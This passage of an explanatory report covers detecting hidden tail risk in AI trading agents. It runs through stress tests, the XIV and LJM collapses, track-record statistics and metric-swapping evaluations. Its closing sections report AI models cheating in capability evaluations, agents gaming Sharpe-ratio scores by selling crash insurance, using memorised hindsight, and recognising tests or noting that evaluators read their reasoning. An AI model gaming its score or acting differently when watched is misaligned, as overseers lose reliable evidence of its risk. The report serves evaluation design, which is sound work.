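If buying back the puts at the end costs an extra 10%, the agent that follows the rule has only about $5,000 left. The broker's 10% requirement would not have prevented this, because after the first fall the account had $939,000, more than the $855,000 required for the new puts.

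To find such a rule, the operator can run the agent in a simulated market with a simulated broker that fills its orders and makes margin calls. The simulations should include sudden crashes, slow declines, and falls that pause long enough for the agent to add to its positions. Because an AI agent may make different decisions when given the same prices, the operator should run each price path several times and record the worst result as well as the average. The agent may also behave differently in a simulation than in the market, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

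If an agent or its competitors are large enough to move prices, the simulation must also include the effect of their trades on prices. The collapse of the XIV note on 5 February 2018 is a good example of this effect.

XIV was a Credit Suisse debt security whose value moved in the opposite direction to an index of VIX futures, which are contracts on the future level of the VIX. If the futures rose by 10% in a day, XIV lost about 10%. It was a bet on calm markets and was mostly profitable from 2010 until 2018.

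The products that tracked these futures had to rebalance every day. If a product like XIV had $1 billion of assets and an equal bet against the futures, a 30% rise in the futures would reduce its assets to $700 million and increase the bet to $1.3 billion. It would then have to buy $600 million of futures to make the two equal again. A product with $1 billion of assets that promised twice the daily gain on the futures would also have to buy $600 million. Both would buy at the end of the same day, after prices had risen.

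On 5 February, the S&P 500 fell by about 4%. BIS's *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) describes how other traders, who knew these purchases were coming, began bidding up the futures at about 3:30 p.m. Higher prices forced the products to buy even more. At 4:08 p.m., about 116,000 contracts, roughly a quarter of the market, traded within one minute. Maizels (2018), in *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, notes that volatility in interest rates and currencies rose much less that day, which supports the view that the rebalancing, and not just general alarm, drove the spike.

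*Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021) sets out the losses as investors alleged them, since the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit had to accept their account at that stage of the case. Based on past data, a 4% fall in shares would be expected to raise VIX futures by 15% to 25%, but they rose by nearly 100%. XIV dropped from $108.37 to $72.59 during regular trading and to just over $4 by 4:15 p.m., more than 96% below the previous day's close (BIS puts the fall at 84%). Investors lost about $1.8 billion.

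A historical test would therefore have predicted a loss of 15% to 25%. The prospectus warned that the note's expected long-term value was zero and that Credit Suisse could end the note if it lost 80% in a day. But it also stated that the bank had no reason to believe its own hedging would materially affect the index. The investors alleged that the bank's purchases had already pushed up futures prices in 2011, 2015 and 2016, and that it caused the 2018 collapse deliberately. The court revived part of their case.

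For about an hour that evening, the published value of XIV stayed at $24 or more when the note was worth about $4. The SEC (2021) found that the index behind XIV had an undisclosed feature that repeated the last value after an extreme move. According to the investors' complaint, purchases at inflated prices during that hour totaled over $700 million. A simulated crash should therefore include a frozen price feed, to test whether the agent treats a stale price as a bargain.

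### LJM and OptionSellers.com

LJM, a Chicago fund manager, used the put seller's strategy in practice, selling options on S&P 500 futures, mostly puts, in several funds. The largest, the Preservation & Growth Fund, was open to ordinary investors and held about $800 million. The SEC's *Complaint* (2021) compares what LJM told these investors with its own stress tests.

| | Loss |
|---|---|
| Worst day, as told to the fund's investors | 20% |
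| Internal tests on historical crises | Often near or above 100% |
| Internal test of a 5% fall in the index and a 50% rise in implied volatility: average from January 2016 to September 2017 | 17.6% |
| Same test, early October 2017 | 18.6% |
| Same test, 31 January 2018 | 61.4% |
| Actual loss across LJM's funds, February 2018 | About 80%, or over $1 billion |

LJM claimed that the 20% figure came from testing its portfolio against events such as the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008. According to the SEC, the chief risk officer had doubled the fund's worst daily loss so far, about 9%, and rounded up. LJM's founder, Anthony Caine, admitted that the honest answers to investors' questions about the worst case were ugly and added, "Hell I would run," when he asked staff to prepare a response.

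The internal tests were much better. They used LJM's current positions and showed the danger more than tripling in four months as LJM sold more puts, with strikes closer to the market. The test with a 5% fall used a milder shock than the real one, in which the S&P 500 fell by more than 6% and the VIX rose by 177% over two trading days. That test still predicted a loss large enough to justify immediate action.

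LJM's managers knew the risk had grown. In mid-January, the chief risk officer recommended closing positions, and the portfolio manager had a plan to do so the same day. Caine refused because the funds would have had to take losses they were unlikely to recover by the end of the quarter.

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2021) gives another reason for the managers' calm. They believed that volatility always falls back after a spike, so any losses would be temporary. The portfolio manager testified, "Time will solve the problem." But LJM was trading on margin, and on 5 February its broker ordered the sale of all remaining positions, so LJM's investors would not have benefited even if volatility had fallen back the next morning.

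These accounts come from regulators' allegations. The SEC (2025) later obtained final judgments against both LJM firms, Caine and the portfolio manager, who all agreed to the judgments without admitting or denying the allegations. Caine blamed manipulation of the VIX for the losses, according to Opalesque's *SEC files civil action against CTA LJM* (2021). Even if he was right, LJM's positions could not withstand the spike.

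OptionSellers.com, a Florida firm, sold commodity options for wealthy clients. Its founder had long promoted selling uncovered options as a way to produce consistent results, according to Bloomberg's *Founder of Stricken Hedge Fund Promoted Naked Option Selling*. In November 2018, natural gas prices jumped 18%. INTL FCStone (2019), the broker that handled the accounts, told regulators that about 300 of them had fallen below its margin requirements and that it had closed all their positions. INTL FCStone was the successor to FCStone, which had lost $127 million on natural gas options a decade earlier.

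This time the broker expected the clients to pay. They had lost more than their accounts held, and at the end of 2018 they still owed the broker $30.0 million in total, with no single account owing more than $1.4 million. A stress test should therefore include losses greater than 100% of an account's value.

The founder called the price jump a "rogue wave". Oil & Energy's *Natural Gas Hedge Fund Crash Costs Investors Millions* attributes it partly to gas stocks, which had ended the refill season at their lowest level in 13 years, and to forecasts of cold weather. A sharp rise in winter gas prices was therefore an obvious scenario to test.

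### Are severe scenarios arbitrary?

The main objection to stress tests is that severe scenarios are arbitrary and come without probabilities. An operator who chooses harsh enough shocks can make almost any portfolio look reckless. According to the CFTC, LJM dismissed the results of its historical scenarios as improbable.

The position limit depends on the choice of shock, and mathematics cannot determine which limit is right. Suppose an operator allows the put seller to lose no more than 30% of its capital in the chosen scenario. The agent can sell about 25,000 puts if the scenario is a 20% crash with 60% volatility, but only about 14,000 if it is a 30% crash with 80% volatility.

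But a misleading probability can be worse than no probability. With 20% annual volatility and a zero interest rate, the model behind the Black–Scholes formula gives the S&P 500 about a 1 in 16,000 chance of ending a month at least 20% lower, or about once in 1,300 years. The index fell by more than that on one day in 1987 and again over five weeks in 2020.

The operator can also use the stress test to judge the trade without estimating the exact probability of a crash. The put seller earns $3,670 in a quiet month and loses about $605,000 in the 20% crash. If that were the only possible loss, the trade would break even with one crash about every 14 years, so the operator only has to decide whether crashes are rarer than that. They may be, and the trade would then make money on average, but the position is still much too large because the first crash could force the agent to close its positions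 with most of its capital gone.

An operator can limit the influence of whoever chooses the shocks by fixing a few before looking at the positions and using them for every agent. It should keep these shocks unchanged from month to month and run them alongside the random and searched scenarios. LJM's choice of a 5% fall was arbitrary, but because the shock stayed the same, the rise in the test's result from 18.6% to 61.4% must have come from changes in the portfolio or the market.

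## What a track record can and cannot show

A stress test needs a list of positions. Someone who cannot get that list, such as an investor choosing among agents that other people run, may have only past returns. These show a good deal about an agent's everyday risks but very little about a crash that has not happened yet.

A clean track record is weak evidence about tail risk. The agent in the running example has a 0.8% chance each month of losing 60% of the account, yet it has a 75% chance (0.992³⁶) of going three years without such a loss.

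### How much a clean record rules out

If the true crash rate is p a month, the chance of n clean months is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest crash rate consistent with a clean record at the usual 5% significance level. After 36 clean months, this rate is about 8% a month, or about one crash a year.

Suppose an operator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is the one in the example and a 90% chance that it cannot crash at all. The agent in the example has a 75% chance of three clean years. After three clean years, by Bayes' rule, the probability that the operator has that agent falls from 10% to (0.1 × 0.75) ÷ (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9), or 7.7%.

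| Length of clean record | Chance that the example agent produces it | Highest monthly crash rate it leaves open | A 10% suspicion falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 91% | 22% | 9.2% |
| 3 years | 75% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 years | 38% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| 373 months (31 years) | 5% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

A track record must run for 373 months to have a 95% chance of including at least one crash. No AI agent has a record close to that long, and an operator who switches to a new language model arguably has to start a new one.

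The calculation leaves out how smooth the record is, which can matter much more than the absence of a crash. Suppose that only 1 in 100 harmless agents would reach a Sharpe ratio as high as 4.6 over three years, while nearly every crash-free seller of insurance would. The probability that the agent is such a seller then rises from 10% to 89%. The 1 in 100 figure is an assumption, but the probability still rises as long as harmless agents rarely do so well. A crash-free record is therefore slightly reassuring unless its Sharpe ratio is unusually high, which should worry an operator.

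### Why returns cannot separate skill from imitation

In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) proved that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones based on past returns alone. An unskilled manager who accepts a small risk of total loss has a good chance of imitating a skilled manager's record.

*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) gives a simple method for trying to beat a benchmark without skill. The manager picks a target λ, the factor by which the fund should outgrow its benchmark over T periods. Each period, the manager takes a fair bet that multiplies the fund by λ^(1/T) with probability λ^(−1/T) and otherwise wipes it out. The bets gain nothing on average, and the fund reaches its target with probability 1/λ. Anyone can build such bets from ordinary options.

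Suppose a skilled manager beats the market by 4% a year for five years, which compounds to a factor of 1.22. An imitator has a 1 ÷ 1.22, or 82%, chance of producing the same record. A fee based only on the record pays an imitator who succeeds the same as the skilled manager. Foster and Young found that imitators can still capture a sizable share of the fees even when investors postpone payment, claw back bonuses or penalize poor results.

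"Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers" concludes that postponed bonuses and clawbacks work only if investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy. Until the crash, a skilled manager and an imitator who takes hidden tail risk can report the same returns, and they differ only in what they hold.

AI agents don't collect fees, but an operator who gives more capital to the agents with the best returns is also rewarding them for their track record. The operator can at least inspect its own accounts. A retail customer who copies a stranger's agent because of its performance chart usually can't inspect the agent's account and, like Foster and Young's investors, has to judge by returns alone.

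### A test that allows for a hidden crash

The result concerns pay, and it does not make returns worthless as evidence. Foster and Young (2012), in *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns*, proposed a significance test that corrects for tail risk that has not yet materialised. The 2011 version with Stine works as follows:

1. Subtract the risk-free rate from each period's return, then subtract the part that exposure to the market explains.
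2. Compound what is left to get C, the factor by which $1 would have grown.
3. Reject the idea that the manager has no skill, at significance level p, only if C is greater than 1/p.

The last step uses Markov's inequality. An account that cannot fall below zero, and whose expected value stays at $1, has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20. This holds for any distribution of returns, including one with a crash that has not happened yet. The account therefore has to grow twentyfold to pass at the 5% level.

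The running example easily passes the standard test but fails this one. With 36 clean months, an average return of 0.4% and a standard deviation of 0.3%, the t-statistic is 0.4 ÷ (0.3 ÷ √36) = 8. If returns were normally distributed, luck would produce a result like that less than once in a hundred million tries. But the account has grown only by a factor of 1.15, so the new test gives a p-value of 1 ÷ 1.15, or 0.87, which is no evidence of skill. At 0.4% a month, the agent would need 62 years without a crash to pass the new test.

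Foster and colleagues compare the two tests on an invented Piggyback Fund and on Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company. The Piggyback Fund holds the S&P 500 and adds 2% every six months with an options bet that has about a 2% chance of bankrupting it.

| | t-statistic | p-value on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Piggyback Fund | 17.05 | 0.14 |
| Berkshire Hathaway, 1976 to 2010 | 3.92 | 0.013 |

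The t-test strongly prefers the fund designed to fool it. The new test prefers Berkshire, which grew 79-fold after the adjustments.

The drawback of this protection is that honest agents fail too. A trader who really earns 0.5% a month above the risk-free rate, with no tail risk and a standard deviation of 2%, would have a p-value of about 0.84 after three years.

Hypothetically leveraging the returns makes the test more powerful and lowers Berkshire's p-value to 0.00095. But Berkshire was an obvious choice, and correcting for that by multiplying by the 500 companies it could have been picked from raises the p-value to 0.475. The test allows leverage only if somebody could insure the account against losing everything, which Foster and colleagues estimate would have cost an average of about 0.11% a month for Berkshire. They could not apply leverage to the Piggyback Fund because there was no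 way to insure it. An operator can use the same idea by asking what an outsider would charge to cover an agent's losses beyond, say, 30%, though an insurer would presumably want to see the positions first.

### Regression on option-like factors

Regression offers a way to look for short puts when the positions are unavailable. It splits the agent's excess return in each period, rₜ, into parts:

rₜ = α + β × mₜ + γ × oₜ + eₜ

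Here mₜ is the market's excess return, oₜ is the return from selling puts on the market, and eₜ is noise. The regression estimates the other three numbers. A clearly positive γ means the agent's returns behave like a put seller's. Alpha (α) is the average return that neither exposure explains.

Agarwal and Naik (2004), in *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds*, used option-based strategies in this way. They found that many hedge funds that trade shares had payoffs resembling a short put on the market index, and that the funds' recent performance looked significantly better than their long-run performance.

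If the regression leaves out the option factor, the premium from selling puts can look like skill. A related method adds the square of the market's return to the regression. A negative coefficient on that term indicates losses that accelerate in large market moves. *Gamma Trading Skills in Hedge Funds* reports an average alpha of 0.60% to 0.95% a month for funds with a negative coefficient. Their payoffs resemble a short put, and earlier studies found that the method creates an artificial link between negative coefficients and high alpha. An alpha that large with a negative coefficient is therefore a reason to ask about options.

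The put seller from the stress tests, which has sold puts 10% below the market on five times its capital, shows when this works. In a sudden 5% fall, it loses about 6.1% of its capital, while its response to small moves would predict a loss of only 0.8%. If the extra 5.3 points grow with the square of the fall, a 20% fall would cause a loss of about 88%. Full revaluation gives 60%, so the estimate is crude, but one bad day is enough to show that the position is dangerous. If the index had never moved by more than 1% in a day, noise would probably have hidden the extra loss.

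The choice of option matters too. *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments* points out that Agarwal and Naik used only options 1% out of the money, with strikes 1% away from the market price. Selling a put that close to the market loses money in ordinary bad months. An agent selling puts 20% below the market may show no loss in those months, so a factor based on the closer put could miss it. Trying many strikes helps, but with 36 monthly returns and a dozen factors, some will appear to fit by chance.

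In the running example, the ordinary returns are unrelated to the market, so a regression would show no market exposure and an alpha of 0.4% a month with a t-statistic of 8.

### Market exposure in AI trading agents

Regression is much better at measuring exposures that affect returns every day. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) used it in November on agents built around six language models from four vendors. Beta is exposure to the market, as in the formula above. Each agent started with $100,000, could buy 56 large US stocks but not borrow, and made decisions once every five trading days. The simulations covered three periods: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020.

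Wang regressed each agent's daily returns on four factors: the whole market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In 2022, all six models lost less than the market on average, but they had kept about half of their money in cash, so their smaller losses are not good evidence of skill.

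In a second check, Wang replaced the stock in each of 9,101 purchases and sales with random stocks from the same sector on the same day. If the agents had no skill, their real trades would rank at the 50th percentile of these alternatives on average. They ranked at the 54th, with no sign that unusually many runs did well.

The models tested were small and mid-size and worked from public prices and headlines, so stronger models or agents with better information might do better. The attribution is convincing for these models because market exposure affects returns every day the market moves, and a year has about 250 trading days. The accounts also held no options, so the relationship between market moves and losses was fairly simple.

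A single beta describes only the average exposure over a period. In 2020, the agents had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February, 14% at the low in March, and 42% at the end of June. An agent that bought more shares as prices fell could have the same average exposure and far larger losses.

Wang also ran three models in accounts that let them hold positions worth twice their capital, and none borrowed. This is mildly reassuring about language models' default behavior, but nobody had asked these agents for a high Sharpe ratio.

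### The manipulation-proof performance measure

The Sharpe ratio rewards selling options, as the earlier calculation of its maximum showed. Ingersoll, Spiegel and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, set out to replace it with a score that a manager without skill or information cannot expect to improve. With T returns, it is

Θ = 1 ÷ [(1 − ρ) × Δt] × ln[(1/T) × Σ((1 + rₜ) ÷ (1 + fₜ))^(1−ρ)]

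where rₜ is the return in period t, fₜ is the risk-free rate, Δt is the length of a period in years and ρ is the investor's aversion to risk, usually set between 2 and 4. The result is a yearly rate. A score of 3% means that the investor would be equally happy with a safe asset paying 3 percentage points more than the risk-free rate.

*Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) explains the formula's requirements. The score must rise with returns, so that real profits count. It must penalise large losses more than it rewards equal gains, or managers could raise their scores with leverage alone. It must also treat each period separately, so that managers have no incentive to change leverage after a good or bad start. The power function keeps the score consistent with standard theories of how markets price risk.

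The table applies the measure to the running example, first with an ordinary crash-free record and then with the agent's true probabilities.

| Risk aversion ρ | Score from a crash-free record | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4.8% | −9.6% |
| 3 | +4.8% | −20% |
| 4 | +4.8% | −40% |

The manipulation-proof measure gives the agent a very low score when calculated from the true probabilities, but 4.8% when calculated from the crash-free record, whatever the investor's aversion to risk. The agent's expected score is also very poor, yet it has a three-in-four chance of a good score after three years. The measure resists manipulation only on average across all the records an agent might produce, and an operator sees just one of them.

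Even tail risk that does appear in the record may lower a performance score only slightly. Maillard (2017) found in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* that the measure's penalty for tail risk is small when volatility or ρ is low. With a monthly volatility of 6% and ρ of 3, the measure deducts about 0.54% a month for risk. One unit of negative skewness (a tilt towards large losses) raises that deduction by about 3%, or less than 0.02 percentage points.

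An offshoot of the measure does flag the running example. The doubt ratio estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be to choose the agent's portfolio instead of taking on more risk. It is approximately

2 × average excess return ÷ variance + 1

Rácz describes a study in which Brown and colleagues calculated the ratio for 1,710 hedge funds. They found 34 with a ratio above 150, and other statistical checks for manipulation also flagged 27 of those. The clean record in the running example has a ratio of 2 × 0.004 ÷ 0.003² + 1, or about 890.

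The ratio is easy to evade. If the agent added random trades that raised its monthly standard deviation from 0.3% to 0.75%, its ratio would fall below 150, and its annual Sharpe ratio would still be about 1.8. Lo's Capital Decimation Partners, a hypothetical fund that sold puts through the 1990s, would have had a ratio of only about 20. The ratio also raises false alarms about safe, steady work, since a treasury agent that earns slightly more than the risk-free rate on short-term deposits could easily score in the thousands.

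Operators who use these measures should calculate them with the exact formula. Rácz found that a common approximation, based only on the average and variance, ranked 32 Hungarian funds in almost the same order as the exact formula but penalised risk less. The difference grows with the size of the crash. In the running example with ρ of 3, the approximation gives a true score of about −12% instead of −20%.

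### Tests for smoothed returns

When reported prices lag behind true values, one month's return helps predict the next. A test for smoothing therefore measures the correlation between each return and the one before it.

In the earlier example of smoothing, a fund reported the average of its last three monthly returns. Consecutive reports share two of their three months, so their correlation is 2/3. Without smoothing, the correlation estimated from 36 months of data would typically be within about 0.17 of zero. A three-year record is therefore enough to detect this much smoothing, and the operator can correct for it by multiplying the reported standard deviation by √3.

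Market factors can create patterns of their own, so it is usually better to remove their effect first. *Multiple Testing under High-dimensional Dynamic Factor Model* (2023) did this for thousands of hedge funds with seven standard factors and found serial correlation in the returns of about 33% of them. Serial correlation this common can't be taken as proof of dishonesty, but it does mean that the volatility, the Sharpe ratio and any borrowing limit based on them need correcting.

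The running example passes this test, because its monthly returns are independent. Most sellers of exchange-traded options would probably pass too, since their positions have market prices every day.

### Backtests of VaR and expected shortfall

A backtest compares risk forecasts with what happened next. The traffic-light test described earlier does this for VaR by counting the days when losses exceed the forecast.

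Suppose the agent in the running example forecasts 99% VaR correctly for ordinary days but leaves out the crash. Its crash rate of 0.8% a month is about 0.04% a day. Over three years, the crash raises the expected number of days with a loss above VaR from 7.6 to 7.8, a difference too small to detect by counting those days. If the crash happens, it adds one day to the count, just as a loss of 0.3% might.

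Backtests of expected shortfall (ES) also account for the size of losses, but they are harder to design. A basic difficulty, discussed in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015), is that no scoring rule reliably gives its best score to the correct forecast when ES is forecast by itself, although such rules exist for ES and VaR together. *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) notes that regulators receive the ES forecasts but not the extra information that many tests need, and offers tests that use the ES forecasts alone. In its application to 200 US stocks, satisfactory forecasts required more than four years of data, a fat-tailed model and refitting at least every quarter.

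*On E-Backtesting* (2026) examines a newer method that works for a record of any length and does not rely on restrictive assumptions about returns. One can think of it as a gambler who bets against the forecasts, starting with $1. In each period, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the money on a bet that pays, per dollar staked,

e = (loss − VaR) ÷ [0.025 × (ES − VaR)]

if the loss exceeds VaR, and nothing otherwise. The 0.025 is for a 97.5% ES. If both forecasts are correct, the average payout is $1 for each dollar staked, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. Reaching $20 is then as unlikely as it was in Foster and Young's test, and for much the same reason. The operator can reject the forecasts at the 5% level as soon as it happens.

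Someone who estimates risk from the agent's crash-free months would forecast a monthly VaR of 0.19% and an ES of 0.30% at the 97.5% level. When the 60% loss occurs, e is about 21,000. A gambler who staked only 1% each month would see their money multiply by more than 200, which would be enough to reject the forecasts even after 35 months of losing every bet. The ES backtest can therefore reject the forecasts after one crash, while a count of bad days might never do so. But it gives no warning before the account loses 60%.

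The method is more useful when risk shows up in stages, such as when an agent's losses on bad days grow from 1% to 2% and then 4%. It also suits continuous monitoring, because the operator can check the gambler's money every day without raising the chance of a false alarm. If an agent reports only ES, *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) provides a version that doesn't need the VaR forecast, though the evidence builds up somewhat more slowly.

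### Daily data and many agents

Switching from monthly to daily returns gives an operator about 21 times as many observations, but not 21 times as much information about crashes. The example agent has a 75% chance of producing three clean years, whether they are counted as 36 months or about 756 days.

| Tool | What daily data add |
|---|---|
| Counting crashes | Nothing |
| Foster and Young's test | Almost nothing, because the result depends on total growth |
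| Regression on factors | Much better estimates of exposure, but hardly any improvement in alpha |
| Manipulation-proof measure | Little, unless large daily losses cancel out within a month |
| Test for smoothed returns | More precision, and a view of prices that stay unchanged for days |
| VaR and ES backtests | A great deal, because each day tests a new forecast |

The estimate of alpha improves so little because alpha is an average return, and its precision depends on how many years the record covers. In Wang's benchmark, the standard error of yearly alpha was typically 7.2 percentage points after a year of daily data. At that rate, an agent with a true alpha of 3% a year would need about 23 years of data for its alpha to be two standard errors above zero.

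Many similar agents can provide more information about crashes, but only if they don't all crash together. Suppose an operator has 20 copies of the example agent, each with three clean years.

| How the crashes are related | Chance of no crash among the 20 agents | A 10% suspicion falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Five groups of four, each with its own crash | 24% | 2.6% |
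| All 20 crash together | 75% | 7.7% |

The 20 records provide 60 years of evidence if the agents crash independently, but only three years, the same as one record, if a single event would hit them all. An operator who treats the records as independent in the second case would, on almost no evidence, become almost certain that the agents are safe. Wang avoided a milder form of this mistake by grouping the 91 runs into 18 combinations of model and period before calculating the uncertainty of the average alpha.

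For agents that sell insurance against the same market, the bottom row is the safer assumption. Jiang and Kelly (2012), in *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns*, found a similar pattern in hedge funds. The funds hit hardest in the 1998 crisis also did predictably worse than their peers in 2007 and 2008. Funds that lost value when tail risk was high earned on average over 6 percentage points a year more than funds hedged against it, so investors had good reason to prefer them between crises.

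This persistence suggests that pooling records across crises works better than pooling them across agents. An operator who knows that an agent sells index puts can learn far more from what happened to put sellers in 1987, 1998, 2008, 2018 and 2020 than from 20 agents that all started trading in 2026. But the operator has to know what the agent holds to choose the right comparison.

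## Testing the agent before it trades and watching it afterwards

An agent that has never traded has no positions to stress and no returns to analyse, but its operator can watch how it behaves in a simulated market. The main question for tail risk is whether the agent takes on more of it when doing so improves its score. François and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on hedging programs, and some programs stopped hedging when only the objective changed. With a language model, the operator can change the objective by editing one sentence of the instructions.

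Standard benchmarks do little to reveal hidden tail risk. *Standard Benchmarks Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists eight benchmarks for language models in finance and marks only one as covering risk awareness. Three of the other seven use the Sharpe ratio, which an agent can raise by selling puts.

### A test that changes only the metric

In this test, the agent manages $1 million for 12 months in an invented market. It can hold cash or a share index that stands at 100, and it can buy or sell one-month puts on the index. Each month the index has a 1% chance of suddenly falling 20%. The agent receives a 50-year price history with six such crashes, so it can estimate the risk of a crash.

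As in the earlier stress tests, a put with a strike of 90 sells for $0.073. It pays $10 after a crash, which has a 1% chance of happening each month, so its average payout is at least $0.10. An agent that sells 50,000 of these puts each month collects about $3,670 and pays out at least $5,000 on average. This is a bad trade, but it looks good in the 89% of years without a crash (0.99¹²).

The tester writes six versions of the instructions, which differ only in how they describe the agent's score.

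| Version | Score over the next 12 months | Effect of selling puts on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | Average profit across everything the market might do | Lowers it |
| Expected profit, repeated | The same, word for word | Lowers it |
| Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio | Usually raises it if no crash occurs |
| Customer's wording | "Steady gains and low volatility" | Usually raises it if no crash occurs |
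| VaR limit | Profit, with a one-day 99% VaR below $30,000 | Raises it if no crash occurs |
| Crash penalty | Profit, minus what the positions would lose in a 20% crash | Lowers it |

The VaR limit does not discourage the trade, because a crash has only about a 0.05% chance of happening on any given day.

After every decision, the tester reprices the agent's positions for index falls of 1%, 2% and so on up to 30%, each with a matching rise in implied volatility. The largest loss, as a share of capital, is the agent's crash loss. It depends only on what the agent holds, so the test works even if no crash happens during the 12 months. In half the price paths, the index should fall by 5% early, to show whether the agent adds to its exposure after a loss.

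Each version should run several times on the same price paths, because language models often make different choices in the same situation. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) gave models each trading situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%. The repeated version of the instructions measures this variation. When Barton and colleagues ran identical instructions side by side, the profits still differed by about $3,500.

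The layout of the agent's screen can also distort the result. In the same research, agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. They chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was in a similar market state but not on the list. If the puts always appear at the top of the menu, the agent may sell them for that reason alone, so the tester should shuffle the menu. Apart from the shuffling, the test should use the same settings, tools and menus as the live agent.

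Running each of the six versions three times on each of 20 price paths takes 360 runs, or 4,320 monthly decisions. Barton and colleagues paid $8.25 for 416 decisions by a cheap model and $203.61 for the same number by Claude Fable 5. At those prices, the test would cost between about $90 and $2,100, which is affordable for a firm but not for most retail customers.

### What would count as a warning

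The operator should decide what counts as a warning before running the test. Suppose the average crash loss is 4% of capital for the version scored on expected profit, 6% for an identical repeat of that version, and 27% for the version scored on the Sharpe ratio. The two identical versions differ by 2 points through noise alone, so the gap of more than 20 points between them and the Sharpe ratio version is strong evidence that the agent sells crash insurance when its score rewards doing so.

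The other versions help explain a bad result. If the crash loss is high only under the VaR limit, the agent is probably placing its losses beyond the threshold. If it is high in every version, including the one based on expected profit, the agent may be misjudging options, and a better metric will not fix that. A low crash loss in the version with the crash penalty would suggest that clearer instructions can help.

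An operator who would never accept a crash loss above 30% should investigate even one run with a larger loss, whatever the averages. But 60 runs without such a loss are only modest reassurance. If the runs are independent, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, by the same calculation as for crash-free months. If the three runs on each price path always turn out alike, there are effectively only 20 results, and the rate could be as high as 14%.

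No version of this test appears to have been published for language-model agents, so nobody knows how often they would fail it. Cheating in other evaluations gives some reason for concern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Selling puts to raise a Sharpe ratio breaks no rule, so it may be easier for a model to justify than cheating.

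The tester can also change the risk report the agent receives. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, gave three leading models false reports of severe risk problems while their portfolios were doing fine. All three requested less exposure, with reductions of 0.035 to 0.135 times their capital. Each comparison rests on a single run, so the sizes of these reductions are unreliable. Still, an agent that responds this way might also take on more exposure when a report understates its risk. An operator can test this by giving the agent a report that leaves out the puts it has sold.

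### Models that remember past crises

A historical backtest can mislead, even though it seems more realistic than an invented market, because language models have read about history. An agent that remembers the market crash of March 2020 can sell its shares in February and look careful. In one study that Ren and colleagues describe, a model identified COVID-19 as a risk while reading company earnings calls from 2019. Telling it to ignore later knowledge did not help. Another study found that models could recall exact index levels from before their training cutoff, the date their training data ends.

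The effect on performance can be large. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after the cutoff. Differences between the two periods could explain some of that decline. A separate study found only a modest bias when models predicted the next day's returns from news. We expect memory to matter more for crashes, because people have written so much about them.

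Testing only on prices from after the model's knowledge cutoff removes most of the problem. In one audit, the 2026 models' knowledge ended three to six months before the cutoffs their suppliers claimed, so the stated cutoff seems a fairly safe guide. But the period after the cutoff is short and may contain no crash, so a good result has the same weakness as any short track record.

Testers can also disguise a real crisis. Xue used the 2022 fall in technology shares and the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank, but replaced the dates with step numbers. Hiding dates may not be enough, because models in another study worked out hidden company names and dates from small clues. Testers should also rename the assets and rescale the prices to start at 100.

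Comparing the agent's decisions on the disguised and original versions directly tests whether it is relying on memory. Suppose it holds 70% of its capital in shares in February 2020 when the dates are hidden, but only 20% when they are visible. The prices are the same, so the difference must come from the dates. Ren and colleagues describe a similar audit of forecasts, in which testers showed, hid or shifted the date. All six 2026 models in the audit used hindsight when prompted by the date.

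Some researchers train models only on text from before the test period. In one such experiment, the restricted model's strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. Testing a restricted model helps in judging whether a strategy has any merit, but an operator needs to know how the model they deploy will behave.

Testing on invented crashes avoids the problem because the agent cannot have memorised them. Xue generated 120 artificial markets, from calm to crisis, with different trends, fat-tailed returns and sudden jumps. Xue used them to test a rule-based agent, but the same method would work for a language model. But an artificial market may look artificial, and the agent may detect that it is being tested.

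### Models that recognise a test

In December, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one pre-release test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

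A model that considers whether it is being tested does not always act differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, which combined transcripts with readings of the model's internal state. The automated judge classified 43% of the transcripts as cases where awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, but it did not establish whether the model would have behaved worse without that awareness.

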